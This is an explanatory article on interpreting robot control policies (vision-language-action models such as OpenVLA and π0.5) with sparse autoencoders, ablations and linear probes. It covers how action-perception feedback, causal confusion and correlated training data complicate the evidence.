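# Mechanistic interpretability of embodied agents: reading and editing robot policies with probes and sparse autoencoders

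## Robot policies, their activations and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers the network computes between input and output, and change some of them to see the effect. An embodied agent is a system that acts in a physical or simulated world, such as a robot arm, a wheeled robot or a player in a video game. Its policy is the trained network that controls it, mapping what it observes to what it does next. Mechanistic interpretability of embodied agents is therefore the study of which quantities a policy computes between a camera image and a movement, and which of them the movement depends on.

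Watching a robot fail rarely shows why it failed. If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, the policy may have computed the wrong position for the bowl or triggered the grasp too early. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* to show why an observer cannot tell which error occurred. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) contrast learned policies with traditional robotics in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, noting that engineers can inspect traditional kinematic and control models directly.

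### How an instruction becomes a movement

Most of the research concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs) that control robot arms. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for a robot policy built from a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text. The policy outputs robot actions as text too. Each action consists of eight whole numbers: one to end the attempt, three to move the robot's hand, three to rotate it and one for the gripper, with every continuous quantity divided into 256 bins. Brohan, Brown and colleagues kept training the model on web images and text alongside the robot demonstrations, and the robot could then place an object on a particular number or icon, although the robot data contained no such cues.

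OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, follows the same recipe. At each control step, the policy receives an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and one camera image, with no earlier images (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). Two pretrained vision encoders convert each small square of the image, called a patch, into a vector. A small network called the projector then maps these vectors into the space in which a language model represents words. The words of the instruction also become vectors, which form a single sequence with the patch vectors. Each item in this sequence is called a token.

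The sequence enters the backbone, the part of a VLA inherited from the vision-language model. OpenVLA's backbone is the language model Llama 2, which has 32 transformer layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *ROCKET* (2026). Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the layers. Each layer takes in these vectors, passes information between positions and adds its result to them. The vector that a layer computes at one position for one input is an activation. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the activations at the image patches roughly represent the scene, those at the words represent the instruction, and those at the action tokens represent the coming action. They take their activations from near the middle layer, where the policy represents the scene well, for instance that the gripper is above the bowl.

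OpenVLA then produces seven tokens in sequence, three for the hand's change in position, three for its change in rotation and one for the gripper. For each quantity, *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme movements from widening the bins. The bins replace the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. Software converts the tokens back into numbers, the arm moves slightly and the camera takes another image. This cycle repeats about six times a second on one consumer graphics card. This is closed-loop operation because each action changes the next observation. An open-loop test uses fixed or recorded observations, which the policy's actions cannot change.

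Physical Intelligence's policy π0.5 uses two networks. The backbone receives images from several cameras, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, which the system rounds to discrete values and enters as text tokens (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025). The action expert, a smaller network with its own weights, attends to the backbone and generates the movements. The company's earlier model similarly combines PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, with an action expert of 300 million parameters (*π0*, 2024).

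The expert produces actions by flow matching. During training, it receives real action sequences mixed with random noise in varying proportions and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real actions. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and follows its predictions in ten small steps to produce a usable sequence of movements. This sequence, called an action chunk, here contains 50 future actions with continuous values, all generated together.

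The two designs offer different places to intervene. OpenVLA has one residual stream, while π0.5 has two. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives their widths as 2,048 numbers in the backbone and 1,024 in the expert. Information passes only from the backbone to the expert, which uses intermediate results that the backbone stores. Jin and colleagues left the backbone's last layer out of their experiments because nothing uses its final output, so an edit there could not affect the robot.

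A small disturbance inside OpenVLA can push an action token into a different bin, and the errors then accumulate over the following steps. Jin and colleagues suggest that π0.5 tolerates small disturbances better because its actions are continuous.

### A simulated benchmark and a library of real demonstrations

Much of the evidence comes from one simulator, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 130 tasks for a robot arm and was originally built to study robots that learn one task after another. Three suites contain ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must always put a bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls that differ only in position. LIBERO-Object varies the object that the robot must pick up. LIBERO-Goal varies the goal and keeps the objects and their layout the same. The remaining 100 tasks, 90 short and ten long, mix these kinds of variation.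 Interpretability studies usually combine the three small suites with the ten long tasks, called LIBERO-Long, for a total of four suites and 40 tasks.

A rollout is one attempt at a task. The simulator counts it as a success once a set of logical conditions holds, for example that the bowl is on the plate, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations by people who operated the arm remotely, and researchers commonly fine-tune a VLA on such demonstrations before they examine it. Grant and colleagues put the success rate of fine-tuned VLAs on LIBERO above 90%, but moving an object by a few centimetres lowers it sharply.

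*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) contains 76,000 successful demonstrations on real robots, 350 hours in total, from 564 scenes in 52 buildings. Fifty people steered the same type of arm, a Franka Panda with seven joints, using virtual-reality hand controllers. Two cameras beside the robot and one on its wrist filmed each demonstration, and the system recorded 15 actions a second. The dataset covers 86 tasks, counted by the distinct verbs in the instructions, so "put the cup in the sink" and "put the towel in the drawer" are the same task. The release also includes roughly 16,000 attempts that the operators marked unsuccessful.

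Interpretability researchers can use DROID in two ways. They can feed its stored images to a policy and record the activations, which covers far more varied scenes than LIBERO but is only an open-loop test. They can also run the policy on the same robot platform, where a physical arm moves and a person has to reset the scene after each attempt. These experiments are slower, but only they show how changing a policy's internals affects its performance on a task.

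### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A single control step of OpenVLA produces thousands of activations, each with 4,096 numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why any one of those numbers is unlikely to stand for something like "the gripper holds the bowl". The coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could apply an invertible linear transformation to all its vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a network that behaves identically with different coordinates. Inside a layer's feed-forward part, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so the individual numbers there count as neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

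The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more quantities than it has dimensions by giving each quantity a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks, including one trained to store five quantities of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each quantity was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap makes other quantities appear faintly active when one is active, but rare quantities are seldom active at the same time. High-dimensional spaces also have room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular.

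Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results extend to real networks. Ahmed and colleagues adopt the explanation for robot policies, reasoning that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates. The argument is plausible for a backbone trained on web text before it controlled a robot arm. However, Jin and colleagues warn that a policy can complete its tasks without any general understanding of them, and so may contain no clean, reusable concepts for a method to recover.

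A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is meant to separate the quantities packed into an activation. It is a small, separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the policy, keeping the policy's weights fixed. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder learns one direction for each place in the list and rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its number and adding the results. Each direction is called a feature, and the whole set is the dictionary. Training uses no labels and favours accurate reconstruction from few features. For example, the SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained on OpenVLA have dictionaries of 32,768 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, with about 64 features active at a time. Researchers hope that if the decoder can reuse a direction wherever a certain quantity appears, that direction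 will come to track that quantity and little else.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented example. As the arm descends toward a bowl, three of six features are active: "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper closing next" and "arm going down next". The feature for "gripper near the bowl" is at zero. Together, these activations indicate that the policy is about to close the gripper too soon.

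A single direction may not be enough to represent some of what a robot must track, such as the position of its hand, which varies continuously in three dimensions, or the opening of its gripper, which also varies smoothly. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a helix. An SAE covers the curve with many features, each for a short arc, and someone then has to work out that they belong together. The paper tests an alternative that groups several directions into a block that switches on as a unit. In the open policy MolmoAct2, single blocks predicted the robot's state and task progress better than single SAE features did, and removing a block changed the predicted movement more. When the experimenters edited features to redirect the arm from one object to another, the SAE came close to the blocks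 at two of three sites in the network and did better at the third, though there it needed more features than the other method needed blocks. Comparing those counts somewhat favors the blocks, because each one contains three coordinates.

### Finding information and showing that the policy uses it

Researchers usually look for information in a policy's activations with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a known quantity, such as the height of the bowl, from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new rollouts, the activations contain the height in a form that is easy to extract, but the policy might not use it to choose actions. A feature's name has the same limitation. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a name establishes that the feature is active when the concept is true, but a separate test is needed to determine whether the feature affects the policy's actions.

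Researchers can test whether a feature affects a robot's behavior by ablating it (setting its contribution to zero) or clamping it (holding it at a chosen value at every step). If the feature named "arm going down next" causes the arm to go down, clamping it at a high value should lower the arm, and changing a randomly chosen feature by the same amount should not. Without the random comparison, a movement might only show that the policy reacts to being disturbed.

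Probes can show that a policy's activations encode the language instruction, but not how much the policy's behavior depends on it. Grant and colleagues found that probes easily recover the instruction from the activations of the VLAs they studied, yet four of the five relied on it less than on vision whenever the scene alone made the goal clear. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions, succeeded in 99.2% of rollouts on LIBERO-Object with the correct instruction and in 96.0% with an empty one. On LIBERO-Goal, where the objects and layout are the same for every task, an empty instruction cut success from 98.8% to 12.0%.

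### What does not carry over from language models

Researchers developed most of these tools on language models, whose text output helps them interpret the activations. One technique, the logit lens, multiplies an activation from the middle of the network by the final output matrix to show which words it makes most likely. Another looks for a common theme in the passages of text on which a feature is most active. Jin and colleagues point out that neither transfers cleanly to a robot policy, whose outputs are movements. One could apply the logit lens mechanically to OpenVLA, which emits tokens from a vocabulary, but the result would be a bin number for a displacement along some axis, and no bin means "grasp". The action expert in π0.5 has no vocabulary, so the logit lens doesn't work there.

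Interventions are also harder to judge in a robot policy than in a language model. If someone amplifies a feature in a language model and the next word changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the effect is immediately clear. The same experiment on a robot moves the hand slightly differently, which could be the start of a reach for another object or noise that the next few steps correct. Researchers have to complete the rollout to find out, and by then the outcome reflects both the original edit and the policy's responses to the changed scene. Rollouts also take time, and Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 of them for five VLAs and one policy without language input.

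Recording and editing activations requires access to a model's weights, so the studies use models whose weights are public. Ahmed and colleagues use OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, and Jin and colleagues use OpenVLA and π0.5. Grant and colleagues study π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, which have between 450 million and 7 billion parameters.

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, a successor to π0.5 with about 5 billion parameters (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It is still divided into a backbone, with 4 billion parameters, and an action expert, with 860 million, but its inputs now include a compressed history of camera images, generated images of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, and labels for the speed and quality of the attempt. None of the studies by Ahmed, Jin or Grant and their colleagues includes π0.7, and their results on π0.5 come from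 a policy that received only images, joint readings and a short text description of the task.

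## How feedback between action and perception complicates interpretation

Writing one control step as four equations makes it possible to separate an edit's own effect on a robot's movement from the policy's responses to the changed scene:

$$o_t = O(s_t), \qquad h_t = f(o_t), \qquad a_t = g(h_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ (such as the positions of the arm and objects), $o_t$ is the observation, $h_t$ is the activation under study and $a_t$ is the action. The function $O$ stands for the cameras, $f$ for the layers up to the activation, $g$ for the layers after it and $T$ for the physics. The instruction stays the same throughout, so the equations omit it. In a policy with memory, $h_t$ also depends on $h_{t-1}$.

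If the policy outputs action chunks, $a_t$ is a whole chunk. When Jin and colleagues ran π0.5 on a physical arm, the arm carried out all 50 actions of a chunk, at 30 a second, before the policy received new images. The policy therefore got visual feedback only about every 1.7 seconds.

Suppose an edit adds a vector $\delta$ to the activation at every step, and let a prime mark the edited rollout. The action at step $t$ then differs from the unedited one by

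$$a'_t - a_t = \big[g(f(o'_t)+\delta) - g(f(o'_t))\big] + \big[g(f(o'_t)) - g(f(o_t))\big]$$

The first bracket is the edit's direct effect, the change it makes to the action when the observation is held fixed. The second is its effect through later observations, the change in what the unedited policy would do in response to the altered scene. The second bracket is zero at the first edited step because the edit has not yet changed the scene.

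### The same edit with and without feedback

Suppose a robot's hand is $e_t$ centimetres from its target along one axis, and the policy removes 20% of this error at each step, so that $e_{t+1} = 0.8\,e_t$. An edit pushes the hand 1 cm further away at every step, which gives $e_{t+1} = 0.8\,e_t + 1$. The hand settles 5 cm from the target, where the correction equals the push ($0.2\,e = 1$). If the arm instead replays the movements of an earlier successful rollout, nothing counteracts the push, and after 50 steps the hand is 50 cm off.

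The direct effect is 1 cm per step in both cases. Once the hand has settled at 5 cm, the effect through observations is −1 cm per step, which cancels the direct effect. The hand stays still, as it would at the target without the edit, so comparing late actions would show no difference even though the edit is still operating. A push at a single step is even easier to miss, because only 0.11 cm of it remains ten steps later.

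The 5 cm offset also depends on how strongly the policy corrects itself. If it corrected 5% of its error per step, the same edit would leave the hand 20 cm away. The size of a change in behaviour is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a feature influences the action.

### Correlations inside a loop

Feedback can also mislead an observer who only records rollouts, because a good controller removes the correlations the observer would look for. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller that senses a quantity and adjusts its output to hold that quantity at zero against a randomly varying disturbance. The sensed quantity and the output directly affect each other, yet their correlation was 0.002. The output and the disturbance correlated at −0.999, although the disturbance reaches the controller only through the sensed quantity. Similarly, a good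 thermostat's heating output follows the weather outside, while the room temperature it measures barely changes.

Kennaway's controller is an extreme case, because it reacts about a hundred times faster than the disturbance changes. A robot policy corrects more slowly and leaves larger errors, so its correlations should be less misleading. Correlations alone still can't establish which quantity the policy responds to.

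Jin and Jia (2025) make a related argument about neural networks in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*. In an image classifier, influence runs only from input through activations to output, but an agent's actions also change its next input. A recording of the agent's route and activations therefore doesn't show whether the network's internal state determined the route or merely responded to cues along it. Jin and Jia studied a recurrent network that moves through 10 × 10 grid mazes, receives only the 3 × 3 cells around it, and keeps its memory when it returns to the start. They treated the agent's position and memory vector as one system and looked for cycles in which both repeated.

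Jin and Jia then broke the loop between action and perception by recording the observations along a near-optimal route and feeding this sequence to the network repeatedly, whatever moves it made. Starting from random memory states, the activations returned to the earlier cycle, and they concluded that the network had internalised the route. They also found activations that mirror the shape of the agent's paths.

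This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Many stable networks settle into a repeating response when given a repeating input, and Jin and Jia kept only the runs whose actions matched the original route. Their comparison with an untrained network helps somewhat. They measured the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a small disturbance grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative). It was typically −0.004 in the trained network and +0.028 in the untrained one, so the trained network was barely stable.

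### A policy's own behaviour produces its data

Most changes in a robot's camera image result from its earlier movements. A feature that is active just before the gripper closes may represent the coming grasp, but it may equally track the phase of the task or the hand's lowered position, which results from previous actions. The ambiguity remains even when a policy receives only one image at a time, as OpenVLA does, because that image includes the arm.

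de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, identified this problem in policies that learn from demonstrations. In their example, two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, and only one of them receives the part of the image with the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network that receives it can learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's actions well in the recordings and fails on the road. This is causal confusion: the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

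To reproduce the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, this lowered the policy's prediction error on unseen demonstrations but also its score in the game. They cite a similar result from earlier work on simulated driving, where a policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without them. When driving, it covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the version of this effect in which a policy relies on its previous action the copycat problem.

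De Haan and colleagues propose intervention as the remedy. They train one network with randomly chosen inputs masked, so it contains a policy for every possible set of causes. They then find the right set by running these policies or asking the expert what to do in selected states.

For someone interpreting a finished policy, the corresponding control is phase matching, or comparing activations only between moments at the same stage of a task. For example, one could collect moments when the hand is just above the bowl, some followed by a grasp and some not. A feature that only tracks the phase would have similar values in both groups. Matching by step number is less reliable because rollouts progress at different speeds.

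### Objects, places and movements vary together

Demonstrations of the same task tend to be similar. If the cup is always on the left, "cup", "left side of the table" and "reach left" occur together, and features for the three would have nearly the same activations. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always beside a bowl. The robot may infer the cup's position from the bowl and still grasp the cup every time.

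If the bowl is always 10 cm beyond the cup in the demonstrations, they can't show which object a policy uses to locate the cup. Let the cup be at position $x$ and the bowl at $y = x + 10$. The rule "reach to $(1-w)\,x + w\,(y-10)$" gives the correct position for every value of $w$, from a policy that uses only the cup ($w=0$) to one that uses only the bowl ($w=1$). If an experimenter moves the bowl another 10 cm beyond the cup and leaves the cup in place, the hand misses by $10w$ cm, so the experimenter can calculate $w$ from the size of the miss.

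Experimenters can therefore control for this problem by moving objects, which is easy with robots because they can choose how each rollout begins. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses this freedom during training to identify and mask misleading observations. It tests the method on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with a two-jointed arm.

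Displacing one object changes its location and usually the movement the robot must make, so such trials alone can't separate the two. Swapping two objects changes which object is in each place but keeps both places occupied. Jin and colleagues did this with their physical arm, which had to approach either red or yellow chips. They balanced the two layouts so that the arm could not succeed by repeating one trajectory.

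### Edits lead into unfamiliar states

The policy in the worked example corrects its error at any distance from the target. A trained policy has learned to do so only in situations like those in its demonstrations, and an edit can take it outside them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis, building on an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell. If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the states that the expert visits, its expected total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$, where the loss at each step is at most 1. A single mistake may lead to unfamiliar observations, after which every remaining step can go wrong. With one error per 1,000 steps and a task of 120 steps, isolated errors would average 0.12 per task, while the bound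 allows an extra loss of 14.4.

This is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also show that the cost grows only in proportion to $T$ if the policy has a low error rate in the states it visits itself and the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. Their training method, DAgger, aims to meet the first condition. It runs the learner, has the expert give the correct action for each state the learner reaches, and adds these examples to the training data.

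Feedback can hide or magnify the effect of an edit. Jin and colleagues saw severe magnification when they replaced OpenVLA's activations with an SAE's reconstructions. Failed rollouts typically ended in near-zero actions. The arm stopped, so the next image was the same as the last, and the policy again produced almost no movement.

A failure after an ablation may have little to do with what the feature represents, and a comparison with a random edit is fair only if both edits are equally large. Removing a randomly chosen feature is often a much smaller edit because the feature is barely active. Jin and colleagues instead measured how far each SAE edit would move the activation, then moved it the same distance in another direction. In π0.5's action expert, reducing a selected feature to 60% of its value lowered success from 99% to 77%. An equally large change in a random direction lowered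 it to 89%, and one along a principal component, a direction of large variance in the activations, lowered it to 79.5%. The random change thus caused almost half as large a drop as the feature edit. The random direction was not entirely arbitrary, because they had picked it from 64 for its fit to key moments of the task.

Shortening the edit limits how far the policy can drift. Jin and colleagues completely suppressed one feature per task in π0.5's action expert, starting from situations in which the unedited policy succeeded:

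| Suppression | Mean success over 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| Selected feature, whole rollout | 16.7% |
| Selected feature, 30 earlier steps | 58.3% |
| Selected feature, last 30 steps | 71.1% |
| Selected feature, last 10 steps | 83.9% |
| Random feature, last 30 steps | 91.7% |

These figures fit the idea that errors accumulate, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a longer edit covers more of the moments when the policy depends on the feature. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On one long task, suppressing the random feature for 30 steps cut success to 26.7%.

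Researchers can isolate an edit's direct effect with an open-loop comparison, in which they feed the same recorded images to the edited and unedited policies and compare the actions. In the worked example, the actions would differ by exactly 1 cm at every step. Researchers can't predict from this comparison whether the arm will compensate. Grant and colleagues count an SAE feature as a mechanism only if it has the same effect in a rollout as in activation injection, where they overwrite the policy's activations with those recorded in a different rollout.

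### Rollouts are costly and success is binary

Each rollout yields one success or failure, which is little information for the time it takes. If a policy succeeds 70% of the time and an experimenter runs 50 rollouts with an edit and 50 without, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 18 percentage points. At 50 rollouts per feature, testing all 32,768 features in one of OpenVLA's SAEs would take more than 1.6 million rollouts. Researchers therefore test a handful of features, and how they choose them affects what they can find.

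A binary measure of success also discards most of what happened in a rollout. In the worked example, the edit would appear to have no effect if the task tolerated 6 cm of error, and to cause complete failure if it tolerated 4 cm. Graded measures of movement, such as the distance between the hand's edited and unedited paths, capture the size of the effect. In OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues found that ablating features linked to key moments of a task shifted the path by 4.47 cm on average even when both rollouts succeeded, compared with 1.84 cm for randomly chosen features. They did not match the two sets of ablations for size, so part of the gap may reflect larger changes to the activations.

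### A compressed policy that passed its offline checks

*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) traces one failure through the feedback loop between action and perception. Jia reduced Octo, an open robot policy, from 12 transformer layers to eight and trained the smaller network to imitate the original. On 600 recorded trajectories, the compressed policy matched the original almost exactly in predicting the gripper's state and the direction of movement. When the policies controlled a simulated robot arm that had to put an aubergine in a basket, the original succeeded in 40 of 72 rollouts and the compressed policy in none.

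Counting the stages of 24 rollouts showed where the attempts ended:

| Policy | Moved the object | Grasped it | Held it | Reached the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 20 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Compressed policy | 18 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| After more training on the same data | 19 | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| After training with extra data from similar tasks | 20 | 12 | 10 | 0 |

The compressed policy also commanded less upward movement than the teacher, especially in the last third of a rollout. Jia measured this in only four starting situations. The policy grasped the object in just two of the four, which made a comparison by phase impractical, so Jia divided the rollouts by step count.

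Adding a constant upward movement of 2 to 20 mm to the command at every step, much like the edit in the worked example, never produced more than one success in 36. The same offsets harmed the healthy teacher, whose successes fell from 19 in 36 without an offset to 16 at 2 mm, 8 at 4 mm and none at 8 mm. Jia then set a lower limit on the vertical command once the gripper began to close. The arm still grasped the object about as often, but at most two of 36 rollouts succeeded. The policy's failure to lift was therefore part of a wider fault in how it responded to its situation.

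Retraining worked when Jia replaced half of each training batch with successful teacher rollouts from the simulator. On layouts that did not appear in those rollouts, the retrained policy succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts and the teacher in 17. A policy trained the same way but without the new data succeeded in at most one of 36 attempts at any checkpoint.

Jia's preferred explanation is that the compressed policy lacked training on the states its own actions led to, as the analysis by Ross and colleagues would predict. However, the new data came from states the teacher reached, included only successes, and introduced the simulator's images, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. The offline checks are also hard to compare with the rollouts, because they used trajectories from real robots while the rollouts took place in simulation. The teacher handled that change, and the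 compressed policy still managed the early stages, so unfamiliar images alone are an unlikely cause. Testing both policies on recorded simulator images would separate the effect of the change in setting from the effect of feedback.

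## Linear probes for scene state, maps and plans

To fit a linear probe for a quantity such as the position of a bowl, researchers feed observations to the policy and store the activation $h_i$ that one layer computes for each, a procedure that *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) sets out for π0.5. They pair each activation with the true value $y_i$, which a simulator can supply exactly, and look for a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that bring $Wh_i+b$ close to $y_i$. For a continuous quantity the usual method is ridge regression, which minimises

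$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - (W h_i + b)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe could fit its training data almost perfectly by chance, because an OpenVLA activation has 4,096 numbers and a few dozen rollouts contain far fewer independent situations. For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl, researchers use logistic regression, which computes $\hat y = \sigma(Wh+b)$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which serves as a probability.

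Yes-or-no probes usually get an accuracy, and continuous ones an $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average $\bar y$ scores 0. The test data should be whole rollouts held out from training. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so splitting individual steps at random would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.

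A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to what the policy has learned. Researchers can check this by fitting the same probe to a network with the same design but random weights. Random layers still pass on much of their input, so only the gap between the two scores reflects training. A probe fitted to the raw input shows how well the probe can score without the network. Shuffling the labels before fitting should reduce the score to chance, and if it doesn't, information has leaked from the training data into the test.

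Shuffling labels across single steps is a weak control for robot data because most labels follow the course of the task, so a probe that tracks only elapsed time will beat it. Swapping whole label sequences between rollouts preserves the time course. A probe that still scores well after the swap is probably decoding only the stage of the task.

A high probe score on new rollouts shows that a linear readout can recover the quantity from that layer, in situations like those tested. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines representation only relative to a class of readouts and a permitted error. A policy can meet this definition without using the information. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be at another token position or in a form that a linear model can't extract.

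### Grounded representations

A grounded representation tracks the state of the world across changes of appearance, and altering it changes the action accordingly. Suppose a probe recovers a bowl's position. The probe must keep working when the bowl is another colour, the light changes, or the arm is somewhere unusual for that stage of the task. Shifting the encoded position 5 cm to the left should also make the hand reach 5 cm further left, and it isn't enough for the hand to miss the bowl.

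Probes can recover an instruction that a policy barely follows, which is the situation *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) is named for. Conversely, a policy may reliably find a black bowl by acting on a representation of "black and round", which identifies the bowl only until someone puts another black, round object on the table.

### Object states and positions in robot policies

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, looked for simple facts about the scene in OpenVLA's activations. They recorded activations at the input to the language model and after each of its 32 layers, and trained two probes at each of these 33 points. One probe predicted whether each of up to 224 statements about objects was true, such as "bowl 1 is on the plate". The other predicted up to 12 facts about the action, such as whether the gripper holds a bowl and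 which object the hand should move towards. The data came from five successful rollouts of each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks. They assigned whole rollouts to training or testing, and dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training steps.

Accuracy exceeded 90% in most layers for both kinds of statement and was clearly lower at the input. Lu and colleagues had expected object states to appear in earlier layers than action states, but found no such order.

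The accuracies are hard to interpret. A statement that is true in 3% of steps passes the filter, and a probe that always answers "false" is right about it 97% of the time. Lu and colleagues did not balance the classes, and they report no comparison with an untrained network or shuffled labels. They also acknowledge that the tasks were too uniform, since only the positions of the two bowls vary. The instruction states where the target bowl is, so a probe that recovered the instruction and the stage of the task could answer many of the questions without locating anything in the image.

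The experiment therefore tests neither condition for grounding. Lu and colleagues had a more modest, practical aim. They passed the predictions to DIARC, a rule-based system that keeps a list of facts about the world and could detect contradictions, such as a bowl being both on the plate and in the drawer. This monitoring requires only that the predictions be correct, whether or not the policy uses the same information.

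*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* describes a stricter test on the open policy MolmoBot. Like π0.5, MolmoBot has a backbone and an action expert, but its backbone receives no joint readings, so it has to infer positions from images. The experimenters teleported the simulated arm and the target object to many places, which broke the usual link between the gripper's position and the stage of the task, so probes couldn't succeed by tracking the stage. They then fitted ridge probes to the backbone's activations. In houses not used to fit the probes, $R^2$ was 0.92 for the gripper's position and 0.75 for the target's, with errors smaller than the gripper's width.

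A single probe can underestimate what a layer contains, as it did for the distance between hand and target. Separate probes for distances below 15 cm and from 15 to 70 cm did better than one probe for the whole range, and their directions were almost perpendicular. After the experimenters erased 32 directions that carried the longer distances, $R^2$ for those distances fell from 0.84 to nearly zero, while $R^2$ for short distances remained at 0.71.

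The experimenters also tested probes for target contact and task phase by disturbing the normal course of a task. The contact probe was right 91.3% of the time in ordinary rollouts, where contact comes at a predictable stage. It still did well above chance when the experimenters moved the object to force an early touch or a slip. The phase probe did worse. When they froze the arm during the reach, the decoded phase shifted towards "grasp", and the policy commanded a closed gripper more often. The action expert evidently infers the phase from motion, so a pause can make the inferred phase wrong.

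Gripper position and contact in MolmoBot are fairly well grounded by the first condition, but task phase is not. Testing the second condition requires editing the activations. Moving the activation along the axis that separates an open gripper from a closed one reversed the gripper command. This is the right kind of change, but the edit may have changed a command the network had already chosen rather than its estimate of the gripper's state. Probe accuracy can't distinguish between these two cases.

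### Predicting the next scene

A policy could represent the current scene without representing how actions change it. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenVLA contains a world model, an internal model of how the environment changes. They represented each camera image as a vector $e_t$, the average of its patch embeddings, and trained probes on activations from four of OpenVLA's layers to predict the change $e_{t+K}-e_t$ over the next $K$ steps. The data consisted of 66,931 steps from 400 LIBERO episodes, split chronologically into training, validation and test sets.

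The best probes for each suite achieved these $R^2$ values on the test data:

| Suite | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Molinari and colleagues ran 123 label-shuffling tests, and the probes could not predict the shuffled changes in any of them. In every suite and at every interval, probes with access to activations beat probes that received only the current embedding $e_t$. The advantage was smaller and less consistent in an early version of OpenVLA. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA develops an implicit world model during pretraining.

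The increase with $K$ is weak evidence for this, because simple statistics predict it. Suppose one coordinate of $e_t$ has constant variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with its own value $K$ steps later. An unusually high value will then tend to fall and an unusually low one to rise. The best linear guess of the change, using the current value alone, has

$$R^2 = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

This gives 0.05 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.5 for $\rho = 0$. As the interval grows and the correlation falls, $R^2$ rises towards 0.5 even if the prediction uses no knowledge of robots. Probes on the current embedding also benefit from this effect, so the relevant measure is the advantage of the activations over the embeddings. That comparison is still uneven, because in 12 of the 16 cases in the table the best probe received both the activations and the embedding.

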